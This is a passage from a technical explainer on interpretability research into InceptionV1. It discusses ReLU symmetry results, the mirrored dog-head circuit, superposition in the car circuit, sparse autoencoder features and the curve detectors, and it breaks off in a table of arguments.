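
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

so a network can use pairs of neurons to pass a value through unchanged. Consider one that returns its two inputs, $x$ and $y$, using hidden neurons for $x$, $-x$, $y$ and $-y$. Rotating the input by any angle rotates the output by the same angle, so the whole network is equivariant to rotation. With input (1, 0), the hidden activations are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With the input rotated by 45 degrees, they are about 0.71, 0, 0.71 and 0. No reordering or rescaling turns a list with one non-zero number into a list with two, so the hidden layer does not share the network's symmetry.

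Bökman and Kahl (2023) found in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that an equivariant ReLU network need not have equivariant layers, but they conjectured that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will have them. In their experiments with mirrored images, merging a network with a mirrored version of itself was typically easier than merging two different networks, as one would expect if many neurons already have mirrored partners.

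Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Some networks had to reproduce each image and others had to classify it. In the second half of training, an extra penalty pushed them to treat mirrored images consistently. The researchers then sorted the 64 first-layer filters by eye.

When the first layer used tanh, an activation function for which the theorem's assumption is well established, the filters were symmetric, had a mirrored copy, or had a mirrored and negated copy, as predicted. Tanh allows negation because changing the sign of its input only changes the sign of its output. When the first layer used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that satisfies the same identity, many filters instead had a negated copy without any mirroring. This was clearest in the networks that had to reproduce the image,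 where passing values through unchanged is useful. In another network, which had eight attention heads, two heads swapped patterns when the image was mirrored, while most of the others mirrored their own.

These experiments are illustrations, as Shahverdi and colleagues say. None of the networks used the plain ReLU, and only the one with attention heads included convolutions. A strong penalty on large weights also made the filters more distinct. The extra penalty for inconsistency pushed the networks towards the symmetry that the theorem assumes, whereas nothing in InceptionV1's training pushed it towards rotational symmetry.

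Whether the theorem covers a given ReLU network depends on its weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, prove that identifiable weights exist for any fully connected architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input. In their experiments on untrained networks, the probability of having no hidden symmetries rose towards 1 as width increased and fell towards 0 as depth increased. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extend the existence result to every fully connected architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons. They find whole regions of identifiable weights, but also regions of non-identifiable weights where no smaller version of the network could compute the same function.

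Checking adjacent layers is not enough to rule this out. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives examples in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the complete network is not. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that equivalent networks can even differ in depth. For instance,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)\bigr)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

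for every $x$. Both sides limit $x$ to the range from 0 to 1, but the left side uses two layers of ReLUs and the right side one. Nobody appears to have established whether the trained weights of InceptionV1 are identifiable.

The theorem does not apply to rotation in InceptionV1, because the network as a whole is not equivariant to rotation. Its car detector responds to windows above wheels, and the stripes in mixed5b seem to preserve information about vertical position. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the early layers contain curve detectors in ten orientations. It is more relevant to mirrored pairs, because a good classifier should give nearly the same answer for a picture of a dog and its mirror image. However, the theorem assumes exact symmetry, and it does not predict which features will form pairs or explain why training produces a symmetric function.

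The rotated families may arise because small patches of photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, even though whole scenes have a top and a bottom. This would fit the change from rotated copies in the early layers to mirrored pairs in the middle ones, where each neuron responds to a larger part of the image. Training the same network on photographs turned to random angles would test this explanation. If it is right, that network's rotated families should extend into the middle layers, and its dog snout detectors should come in many orientations instead of two.

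## The dog-head circuit: a detector built from two separate cases

InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog snouts that point left and right. The direction makes no difference to the breed, so later neurons need to respond to a dog facing either way. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace how the network does this for dog heads over four layers. Two mirrored pathways detect corresponding parts of left-facing and right-facing heads, and they inhibit each other at each step. Neurons that combine the two pathways then respond to a head in either direction.

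Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects several cases separately and then combines them in one neuron. The pattern also occurs much earlier in the network, in conv2d1, where some neurons respond to an edge whichever side is dark because detectors for both versions excite them.

The network could have detected dog heads more simply, with one neuron that responded to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its window, regardless of their arrangement. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it had learned to handle the two directions separately.

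### The neurons in each layer

Olah and colleagues link the neurons in their diagrams to pages that show their weights. The table lists the neurons in the overview of the circuit.

| Layer | Neurons | Part in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 303, 404 | the circuit starts here |
| mixed4a | 222, 234, 308, 325 | include detectors for heads facing one way |
| mixed4b | 384, 409, 418, 429, 431, 443 | 429 and 443 detect a head with a neck; 418 responds to a head facing either way |
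| mixed4c | 254, 407 | the circuit ends here |

When a dog faces left, its head is to the left of its neck. A neuron for a left-facing head with a neck should have positive weights from left-facing head detectors on the left of its window, and the mirrored neuron should have positive weights from right-facing head detectors on the right. The weights from mixed4a 222 and 308 to mixed4b 429 and 443 fit this pattern, since each head-with-neck neuron detects the head only on the correct side.

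*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al.) describes a similar layout in the detectors for a human beside an animal. Human detectors excite such a neuron on the side where the human should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other neurons, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it on the human's side and excite it on the other.

Mixed4b 418 combines the two directions. The drawing of this step shows its weights from mixed4a 222, 234, 308 and 235, though 235 is not in the overview. The regions of positive weight extend from the centre of the window in a different direction for each kind of head. Olah and colleagues explain that this lets the snouts converge on the same point.

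Suppose that a head detector is most active at the middle of a head and that the snout is one grid position away. The snout of a left-facing head is one position to the left of the detector's peak activity. For mixed4b 418 to respond most strongly with the snout at its centre, detectors for left-facing heads have to excite it from the right of its window, and detectors for right-facing heads from the left. Along one row, the weights for positions −2 to 2 might be [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] for left-facing heads and [1, 1, 1, 0, 0] for right-facing ones. The neuron's activity would then centre on the snout in both cases. If the weights were symmetric and the same for both kinds of head, it would centre on the middle of the head.

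### Why the cases need ReLUs

A circuit that separates the two directions can check how the parts of a head are arranged. Let $s_L$ and $s_R$ be 1 if there is a snout on the left or right of the window, and let $n_L$ and $n_R$ be the same for a neck. A minimal detector for a head facing either way is

$$U=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_L+n_R-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s_R+n_L-1)$$

The first ReLU is on only when the snout is on the left and the neck is on the right, and the second is on only for the mirrored arrangement. If the snout and neck are both on the left, each sum is 0 and so is $U$.

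Without the ReLUs, the same weights give $s_L+s_R+n_L+n_R-2$, which counts snouts and necks wherever they are. This is the simpler jumble detector that InceptionV1 could have learned.

Choosing different weights would not help. If a single weighted sum exceeded some threshold $t$ for both correct arrangements, the two sums would add up to more than $2t$. The two wrong arrangements, with both parts on the left or both on the right, use the same four weights, so their sums would also add up to more than $2t$. At least one wrong arrangement would then exceed the threshold.

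The inhibition between the pathways also depends on ReLUs. Let $L$ and $R$ now be the total evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and suppose that

$$l=\mathrm{ReLU}(L-R),\qquad r=\mathrm{ReLU}(R-L),\qquad U=\mathrm{ReLU}(l+r)$$

| $L$ | $R$ | $l$ | $r$ | Union neuron $U$ | Same circuit without ReLUs | Neuron that computes $L+R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
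| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The union neuron computes XOR, so it is on when there is evidence for exactly one direction. Without the ReLUs, the two pathways cancel, as they do in the boundary detector mixed3b 345. The neuron that adds $L$ and $R$ also responds to either direction, but most strongly when both are present.

Olah and colleagues claim only that the circuit has "some XOR like properties", which is sensible because the result depends on how strong the inhibition is. If each pathway subtracts $c$ times the evidence for the other, with $c$ between 0 and 1, a single head gives 1 and two opposite heads give $2(1-c)$. Two opposite heads therefore give 0 when $c=1$, which makes the circuit an XOR, 1 when $c=0.5$, which makes it an OR, and 2 when there is no inhibition.

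The inhibition may be useful mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. Fur and eyes look much the same from either side, so a left-facing head might give $L=1$ and $R=0.6$. Full inhibition then leaves $l=0.4$ and $r=0$, which weakens the signal but keeps only the left pathway active. On this account, the XOR-like result is a side effect of sharpening the contrast between the two cases, since photographs rarely contain two opposite heads in the same place.

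### A picture of two dogs

The table rows with only one direction present cannot distinguish the union neuron from one that adds the evidence. A test needs both directions within the same window. Two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph would not be enough, because each would fall in a different window.

Two dog heads nose to nose would make a good test image. The right-facing head is on the left and the left-facing head is on the right, with their snouts meeting near the centre, so each is in the region where it should excite mixed4b 418. Based only on the weights into that neuron, the pair should produce a stronger response than either head alone. But inhibition between the pathways in earlier layers should weaken the response, possibly to below the response to one head.

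One can measure the effect by recording the neuron's pre-activation $z$ for both heads, each head alone, and the background alone:

$$I=z_{\text{both}}-z_{\text{left}}-z_{\text{right}}+z_{\text{neither}}$$

For the circuits above, $I$ is 0 for simple addition, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. A negative value could also mean that a second object of any kind reduces the response, so the experiment should include pairs of heads that face the same way. It should also vary the distance between the heads, since the inhibition covers only a limited area. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to make dog heads at different angles, which would keep the fur, lighting and background the same.

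The real neuron may fall between these cases. According to a note in *Zoom In*, parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. If such a route adds half of $L+R$ to the union neuron in the table, one head gives 1.5 and two opposite heads give 1, so the second head lowers the response without eliminating it. A direct route could also help the neuron detect a dog facing the camera, which may provide equal evidence for both directions and would then get no response from a pure XOR circuit.

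### What supports the reading

The account in *Zoom In* relies on drawn weights and on labels for the neurons, which are harder to establish in this circuit than for curves. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 conference tutorial, Olah asks whether mixed4b 409 really detects dog heads. It might be a snout detector with a large window, or it might respond to a fur texture found only on heads. Olah's answer relies on the neuron's optimized image, which shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head.

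By a rough estimate in the same slides, the group had by then understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage of early vision. Early vision ends at mixed3b, so 12 of the 14 neurons in the overview of the dog-head circuit are outside the part the group knew best.

The weights are approximate too. According to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give, channels 384 to 447 of mixed4b form its 5x5 branch, which includes all six of the circuit's mixed4b neurons. Their inputs from mixed4a therefore pass through a bottleneck with 24 channels, or 600 ReLUs in each 5x5 window. Multiplying the weights together leaves out these ReLUs. Max pooling also separates mixed3b from mixed4a. The mutual inhibition could therefore be stronger or weaker on real images than the drawings suggest, though this doesn't make the account wrong.

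An experiment that changes the network is better evidence. Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-with-neck detector made the network misclassify animals that face right. We would expect this if the neuron carries information that the left-facing pathway cannot replace. However, the slides omit the number of images, the size of the effect and the method of removal. They also omit results for left-facing animals, which matter because removing a neuron that was important for animals in general would cause errors in both directions.

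Removing a whole neuron also doesn't test the union or the inhibition. One could test them by setting only the negative weights between the two pathways to zero. If this interpretation is right, mixed4b 418 should then respond more strongly to two dogs nose to nose, while its response to one clear head should change much less.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues said they planned to analyse the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing its weights. None of the nine articles Distill lists in the series is this study. A search elsewhere found only the result in the slides, and no independent replication of the circuit.

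The closest later work is Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), which trained sparse autoencoders on the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. These describe each activation vector with 32 active features from a dictionary 16 times the size of the layer. In mixed4b, Bozoukov found features for animals facing left and for animals facing right, both of which fed into a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c. Bozoukov traced the connection by removing the activation vector most related to a feature, finding the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looking for the feature most similar to that vector.

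The features for direction are mostly in the 5x5 branch of mixed4b, as are the six neurons in the Distill circuit. That branch has only 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Bozoukov's union occurs one layer later than the one at mixed4b 418. Bozoukov also describes the combined feature in two ways, as a detector for animal faces in a caption and in terms of animals near the bottom of the image in the text. Bozoukov did not measure inhibition between the two directions, so the study is stronger evidence for separate cases than for the XOR-like behaviour.

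### Separating a neuron's cases by their inputs

A neuron such as mixed4b 418 is "multifaceted", a term that *Zoom In* takes from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. They pointed out that the usual way of optimizing an image assumes that each neuron detects only one type of feature. *Zoom In* calls a multifaceted neuron polysemantic if the cases it detects are unrelated.

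If each case reaches the neuron through different inputs, those inputs can distinguish the cases. Hamblin and colleagues used their pruning method to do this for a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. They sorted the images into two groups, then looked for the connections that preserved the neuron's responses to each group. As a control, they also split the images at random. They also used the method to separate a circle detector's circuit into excitatory and inhibitory parts.

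Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, find the groups from the inputs themselves. Their method takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and calculates an attribution (activation times gradient) for every neuron in the layer below. Each image then has a list of attributions, and k-means sorts these lists into a chosen number of clusters. They treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron and assign a new image to the cluster whose average list is closest to its own. In ResNet-50, this separated one neuron's images of lipstick from its images of boars. For another neuron, which responded to white spots, it separated spots on dark round objects from spots on birds' wings.

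Dreyer and colleagues judged the clusters by cropping each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measuring visual similarity with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Their clustering method gave more distinct groups than clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in a photograph, so an unrelated aeroplane or boat could make two images look different even when the neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon in both. The evaluation uses CLIP in place of human judgement, and they acknowledge that tests with people would be valuable.

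They studied the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, not InceptionV1, but the union neuron in the truth table shows what to expect. Its attributions from $l$ and $r$ would be (1, 0) for a left-facing head and (0, 1) for a right-facing one, so the two directions would form clear clusters. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, so finding two for mixed4b 418 would not by itself show that the neuron combines two cases. The clusters would also have to be well separated and match the direction of the heads. The method also starts from the images that activate a neuron most, so it would miss pictures of two opposite heads if those pictures suppress the neuron, as the XOR account predicts.

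## The car circuit: weights between neurons that carry several features

Mixed4b 418 combines two cases that are both dog heads, but other neurons in InceptionV1 respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Olah and colleagues give the example of mixed4e 55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its optimized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a property that all three share. A neuron like this is polysemantic, and no single label is right for the weights into or out of it.

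Polysemantic neurons seem to be more common in later layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that their share in InceptionV1 increases with depth. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that in InceptionV3, a later version of the network, most of the neurons examined in a layer near the end show some polysemanticity. The third circuit in *Zoom In* suggests how polysemantic neurons arise.

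### A car detector and the layer after it

Neuron 447 in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues draw it with three inputs from mixed4b, neurons 237, 373 and 491. A car has its windows above its wheels whichever way it faces, so this circuit does not need the mirrored pathways of the dog-head circuit.

The car neuron excites several neurons in mixed4d that seem mainly to detect dogs. The diagram shows three of them (mixed4d 241, 277 and 417). The car neuron does not feed into another dedicated car detector in that layer. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, meaning that the network spreads a feature over neurons that also carry other features.

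All these connections pass through bottlenecks. Going by the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give, mixed4d 241 and 277 are in the 3x3 branch and each receive input through 144 × 9 = 1,296 bottleneck ReLUs, while mixed4d 417 is in the 5x5 branch and receives input through 800. The drawn weights are therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a real car excites the three neurons.

### Is the mixing useful?

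Olah and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Mixed4c already has a neuron for cars alone, and the network mixes cars with dogs only afterwards, so the mixing does not come from an inability to separate the two. They think the mixing lets the network use fewer neurons for cars and keep the rest for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still recover the dog feature.

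Storing two features in one number can give less error than storing only one of them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, as $h=f_1-f_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the other. Reading them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ fails only when both are present, because they cancel. The total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as 0 gives an error of $p$. At $p=0.1$, the error is 0.02 when both features are stored and 0.1 when only one is.

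The ReLU is essential here. At $p=0.01$, the ReLU readout explains 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains 50% no matter how rare the features are. InceptionV1 cannot use exactly this scheme because its activations are never negative, but there too, sharing neurons does little harm when the features rarely appear together. In a convolutional layer, features appear together only when they are at the same position in the grid, so a photograph of a dog beside a car may cause no problem.

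The circuit is only partial evidence for this account. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that the features' directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature accurately. The weights from mixed4c 447 to the dog neurons are evidence of overlap. But the diagram in *Zoom In* ends at mixed4d, so it does not include a later neuron that recovers the car or the dog.

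There are other possible explanations too:

- The neurons may track a property that people do not recognize. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that tracks entropy. It would respond to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and look polysemantic to anyone who did not know the concept.
- The layer may have enough room for every feature but store them along directions that do not match its neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that this produces polysemantic neurons without superposition. It is less likely in InceptionV1, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and would distort most such mixtures.
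- Later layers may want the mixture. A neuron that responds to dogs and cars could be useful evidence against, say, every category of food.
- The connections may be interference weights, which training never removed because they did little harm.

Removing the connections and measuring how well the network still recognizes cars would test the last possibility. But a small drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because Rajaram and colleagues found car-detecting neurons outside the original circuit, and these may carry the same information.

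### Twenty-five connections behind one number

Whatever causes the mixing, it makes weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually. The network has only one weight for all of them at each position in the window.

To see what a feature does, one has to add up its effects through every neuron that carries it. Let $D(k,i)$ be the amount that feature $k$ adds to neuron $i$. Leaving out positions, the feature's weight to a later neuron $o$ is

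$$F(k,o)=\sum_i D(k,i)\,W(i,o)$$

Each stored weight $W(i,o)$ is a term in the sum for every feature that neuron $i$ carries. Training adjusts the weights according to how these sums affect the network's final answer, so a single weight may make no sense on its own.

Suppose that three neurons each carry a different dog feature, $d_1$, $d_2$ or $d_3$, and that all three also carry the car feature $c$:

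$$n_1=c+d_1,\qquad n_2=c+d_2,\qquad n_3=c+d_3$$

A later neuron detects cars by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3-2)$.

| Present in the image | $n_1, n_2, n_3$ | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| one dog feature | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| two dog features | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a car | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a car and one dog feature | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| all three dog features | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

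A weight diagram would show three dog neurons, each with a weight of +1, and a reader would conclude that dogs excite the car detector. This is true of the pre-activation, since any dog feature raises it by 1. But a single dog feature never turns the neuron on, and neither do two. Writing the sum in terms of features gives

$$n_1+n_2+n_3-2=3c+d_1+d_2+d_3-2$$

so the car has a weight of 3 and each dog feature a weight of 1. The bias of −2 lets the car through and keeps the dog features out, and a drawing of the weights omits it.

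All three dog features together produce exactly the same activations as a car, which causes a false detection. No later layer could tell the two cases apart from these neurons alone. Shi and colleagues describe a similar collision for three features spaced evenly around a circle. When all three are equally active, they cancel and give the same result as an empty input.

How often the false alarm occurs depends on which dog features share the neurons. If they were an ear, a snout and fur, an ordinary dog would set it off. Three breeds would be a much safer choice. The network could also use another neuron, $q$, that responds to dogs but not to cars. If $q$ is 1 whenever all three dog features are present, then

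$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3-q-2)$$

is 0 for the dogs and still 1 for a car. The diagram would then show three dog neurons exciting the car detector and a fourth inhibiting it. The weights would look contradictory to a reader who had labelled all four neurons "dog".

Recovering a dog feature produces equally odd weights. $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1-\tfrac12 n_2-\tfrac12 n_3)$ gives 1 for the first dog feature alone and 0 for a car, because the negative weights on $n_2$ and $n_3$ cancel the car's contribution through $n_1$. In a diagram, these weights wrongly suggest competition between kinds of dog, since one dog neuron excites the detector and two others inhibit it.

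Sharing neurons this way can let a layer represent many more features than it has neurons. From the 528 neurons of mixed4d, one can choose more than 46,000 groups of three such that no two groups share more than one neuron. If each group carried its own feature, the same kind of detector would work for all of them as long as no more than two features were active at once. Two other features can add at most 2 to a group's total, which the bias removes, but three can cause a false alarm. InceptionV1 may not arrange its features this regularly, and *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that the exact geometry found in toy models is among the results least certain to carry over to real networks.

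### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

In the example, we know which features the neurons carry. For a trained network, someone has to find them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, uses sparse autoencoders, which approximate the activations $x$ at one position:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ has one number for every neuron, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. A ReLU in the autoencoder keeps $f_i$ from being negative. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, so most of them are 0 for any given input.

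Gorton trained one autoencoder on each of the first five layers. The last column of the table gives the number of neurons multiplied by her expansion factor.

| Layer | Part of the layer | Neurons | Expansion factor | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | all | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | all | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3x3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
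| mixed3b | 5x5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Each autoencoder trained on about 5 billion samples.

The known curve detectors in mixed3b have gaps at some orientations. Gorton measured how the dictionary features responded to artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves in the gaps. A weight diagram that includes only the labelled curve neurons would therefore miss some of the information about curves that mixed3b passes on.

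The dictionaries also break the responses of some hard-to-label neurons into separate features. Researchers had been unable to categorize conv2d1 44, whose dictionary features include brightness gradients in several directions and a contrast between colours. Mixed3b 376 responds to boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. Its dictionary has a general boundary feature and another for fur, both in the same orientation.

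The splitting is less clean for mixed3b 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its main features are two single curves and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This supports her suspicion, because if the two curves usually appeared together, a heavier penalty should have favoured using one feature for both.

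Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and does not claim to show how often a dictionary improves on neurons. The results for the mixed layers also cover only one branch each. When she later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, the share of a feature carried by the 5x5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80%, and curve features were among the most concentrated. Many features are therefore spread across branches, and an autoencoder trained on one branch cannot find all of them.

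Bozoukov's autoencoders cover every layer in the car circuit, but the examples are mostly animals and colours. It is still unknown whether the dog neurons of mixed4d split cleanly into dog and car features. Grouping images by a neuron's inputs, as Dreyer and colleagues do, might also separate the two, because the car signal should reach these neurons largely through mixed4c 447.

### Weights from one dictionary feature to another

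A dictionary gives better labels, but the stored weights still connect neurons. To obtain a weight between features, one multiplies three things: how much the earlier feature adds to each neuron, the weights between the two layers, and how much each later neuron counts towards the later feature. The glossary of *Zoom In* already has this formula for combinations of neurons. With positions written out, it is

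$$V(u,v,i,j)=\sum_a\sum_b d_i(a)\;W(u,v,a,b)\;e_j(b)$$

where $d_i(a)$ is the amount of neuron $a$ in the earlier feature's direction and $e_j(b)$ is the weight that the later autoencoder gives to neuron $b$ when it calculates feature $j$. Bozoukov's autoencoders use the same numbers for calculating a feature and for its direction. In others the two can differ, and $e_j$ is then the better choice because it determines when the feature is active.

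In the worked example, the car's direction and the weights to the later neuron are both (1, 1, 1), so the car's weight is 3. This calculation uses only the first two factors. It is exact for the later neuron's pre-activation if the dictionary reconstructs the earlier layer perfectly and no bottleneck lies between the two layers.

Going on to a feature in the later layer adds a problem that neurons do not have. Each later neuron applies its ReLU before the autoencoder combines them:

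$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(c_j+\sum_b e_j(b)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_b)\Bigr)$$

Here $z_b$ is the pre-activation of neuron $b$ and $c_j$ is a constant. The formula for $V$ ignores the inner ReLUs. Suppose an earlier feature adds 2 to the pre-activation of one later neuron and subtracts 2 from another, and the later feature is the sum of the two neurons' activations. The weight between the features is then 2 − 2 = 0. But if both pre-activations start at 0, the second neuron stays off, and the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one. The weight factors that Voss and colleagues use have the same drawback.

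Bottleneck ReLUs and max pooling cause the same errors as in any expanded weight. The autoencoders add two more complications:

- Bozoukov's version keeps only the 32 largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. A strong, unrelated feature can therefore push another out of the top 32 even if the weight between them is zero.
- The reconstruction is not perfect. The part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out also goes through the weights and affects the next layer, but it belongs to no feature and so appears in no diagram.

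Each weight between features may be easier to label, but there are also far more weights to examine, and their long tail is much longer. Between mixed4c and mixed4d, there are 512 × 528, or about 270,000, pairs of neurons. Dictionaries 16 times the size of each layer have about 69 million pairs of features, 256 times as many.

Removing a feature's contribution and running the real network avoids all the linear approximations, but the result holds only for the images tried. Bozoukov's version removes the entire activation vector at one position, so it also removes every other feature there.

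Another option is a transcoder, which is trained to predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features. The transcoder replaces the layer's original neurons, so its weights do not cross their ReLUs. But these weights show how the transcoder computes the output, so one has to check that the original layer computes it the same way.

### Are the dictionary features really in the network?

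Weights between dictionary features are useful only if the network uses those features, which is hard to judge for a continuous property such as orientation. A curve halfway between two detectors' preferred angles may activate both moderately, and an autoencoder with spare features could learn one for that combination. That feature would look like a missing curve detector, although the network might never use the combination as a separate feature. This explanation is less convincing for the widest gaps between preferred angles, where Gorton found no neuron that responds to the missing orientation.

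Interpretable features are not strong evidence either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Gorton's curve plots are more specific than those evaluations because they use controlled images to test a prediction about each feature. They show that the missing orientations can be read from the layer, but not that mixed4a reads them.

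An autoencoder may also combine features that a reader would want to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, reconstructing the activations does not reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, mixed4b might have separate neurons for a car's windows and wheels. If both were always active together at the same position, the autoencoder could merge them into one feature and hide the arrangement that the car neuron responds to.

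Recent work on language models raises the opposite worry, that a dictionary's features may mostly copy the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are imperfect copies of single neurons, and reports a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders trained on a layer's output. The paper casts doubt on whether dictionaries can resolve superposition among neurons in the same layer. Some features, such as one for colour, have no matching neuron, but the paper leaves open whether the original model represents them. Gorton's gap-filling curve features also have no matching neuron, so they need the most testing. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on a convolutional network.

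*Zoom In* also suggested avoiding polysemantic neurons by training networks differently. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) does this by building sparse features into a convolutional network for galaxy images, which makes them part of the computation by design. But we can't use them to learn what the dog neurons of InceptionV1 carry.

The direct way to test a feature in an existing network is to change it and measure the effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) removes features from the last stage of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional classifier, after training it to identify aircraft. Sharma reports that some of the features are still polysemantic and locate their subject only coarsely. In InceptionV1, one could subtract a gap-filling curve feature from mixed3b and measure the response of the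 circle detectors in mixed4a. If they use the feature, their response should fall most for circles whose edge has the missing orientation at the position where the feature was removed.

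## Testing a reading: the curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The Distill group expected to need a week to understand the ten curve detectors of mixed3b, but spent months on them. They tested the neurons with photographs and drawings, examined their weights, and then built a network that detects curves, setting every weight by hand. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah presents this rebuilding as the furthest they went in testing whether the neurons really detect curves. The claim that they do has been tested in more ways than any other reading of InceptionV1, so it is the best case for asking what a test can establish.

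### How the network builds a curve detector

The reading starts with Gabor filters in the first layers, which respond to an edge or a few parallel stripes at one angle. These feed rough line detectors, which feed cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. The line and early curve detectors then feed the ten neurons in mixed3b, which respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels.

At each step, a later detector has positive weights from the earlier detectors that match the curve's tangent, or direction, at each point. For example, a detector for the top of a circle should be excited by horizontal lines at the crest and sloping lines on either side. Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector points in a slightly different direction from the later one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two agree better.

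The inhibition from early curves of the opposite orientation also has a plausible purpose. Early curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the group calls an echo, but the detectors in mixed3b have no echo. Suppose two early detectors, $E_0$ and $E_{180}$, each respond with 1 to their own curve, 0.3 to the opposite curve, and 0.5 to a straight line.

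| Image | $E_0$ | $E_{180}$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(E_0)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(E_0-E_{180})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Curve at 180° | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Subtracting the opposite detector removes both the echo and the response to the line. The real neurons still respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, so their cancellation is incomplete.

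The curve detectors also respond more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which is harder to explain. The group considered several explanations, including the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but did not settle on one. Combing may also be a side effect of how the network builds these detectors. Perpendicular lines in conv2d0 inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1, and a later neuron could use this to limit its own inhibition.

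### Seven arguments, from behaviour and from weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The first four in the table rely on probing a neuron from outside, and the last three use its connections.

| Argument | What the group did | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to activate a neuron, which reliably produced curves | behaviour |
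| Dataset examples | Looked at ImageNet photographs that activate it strongly or moderately | behaviour |
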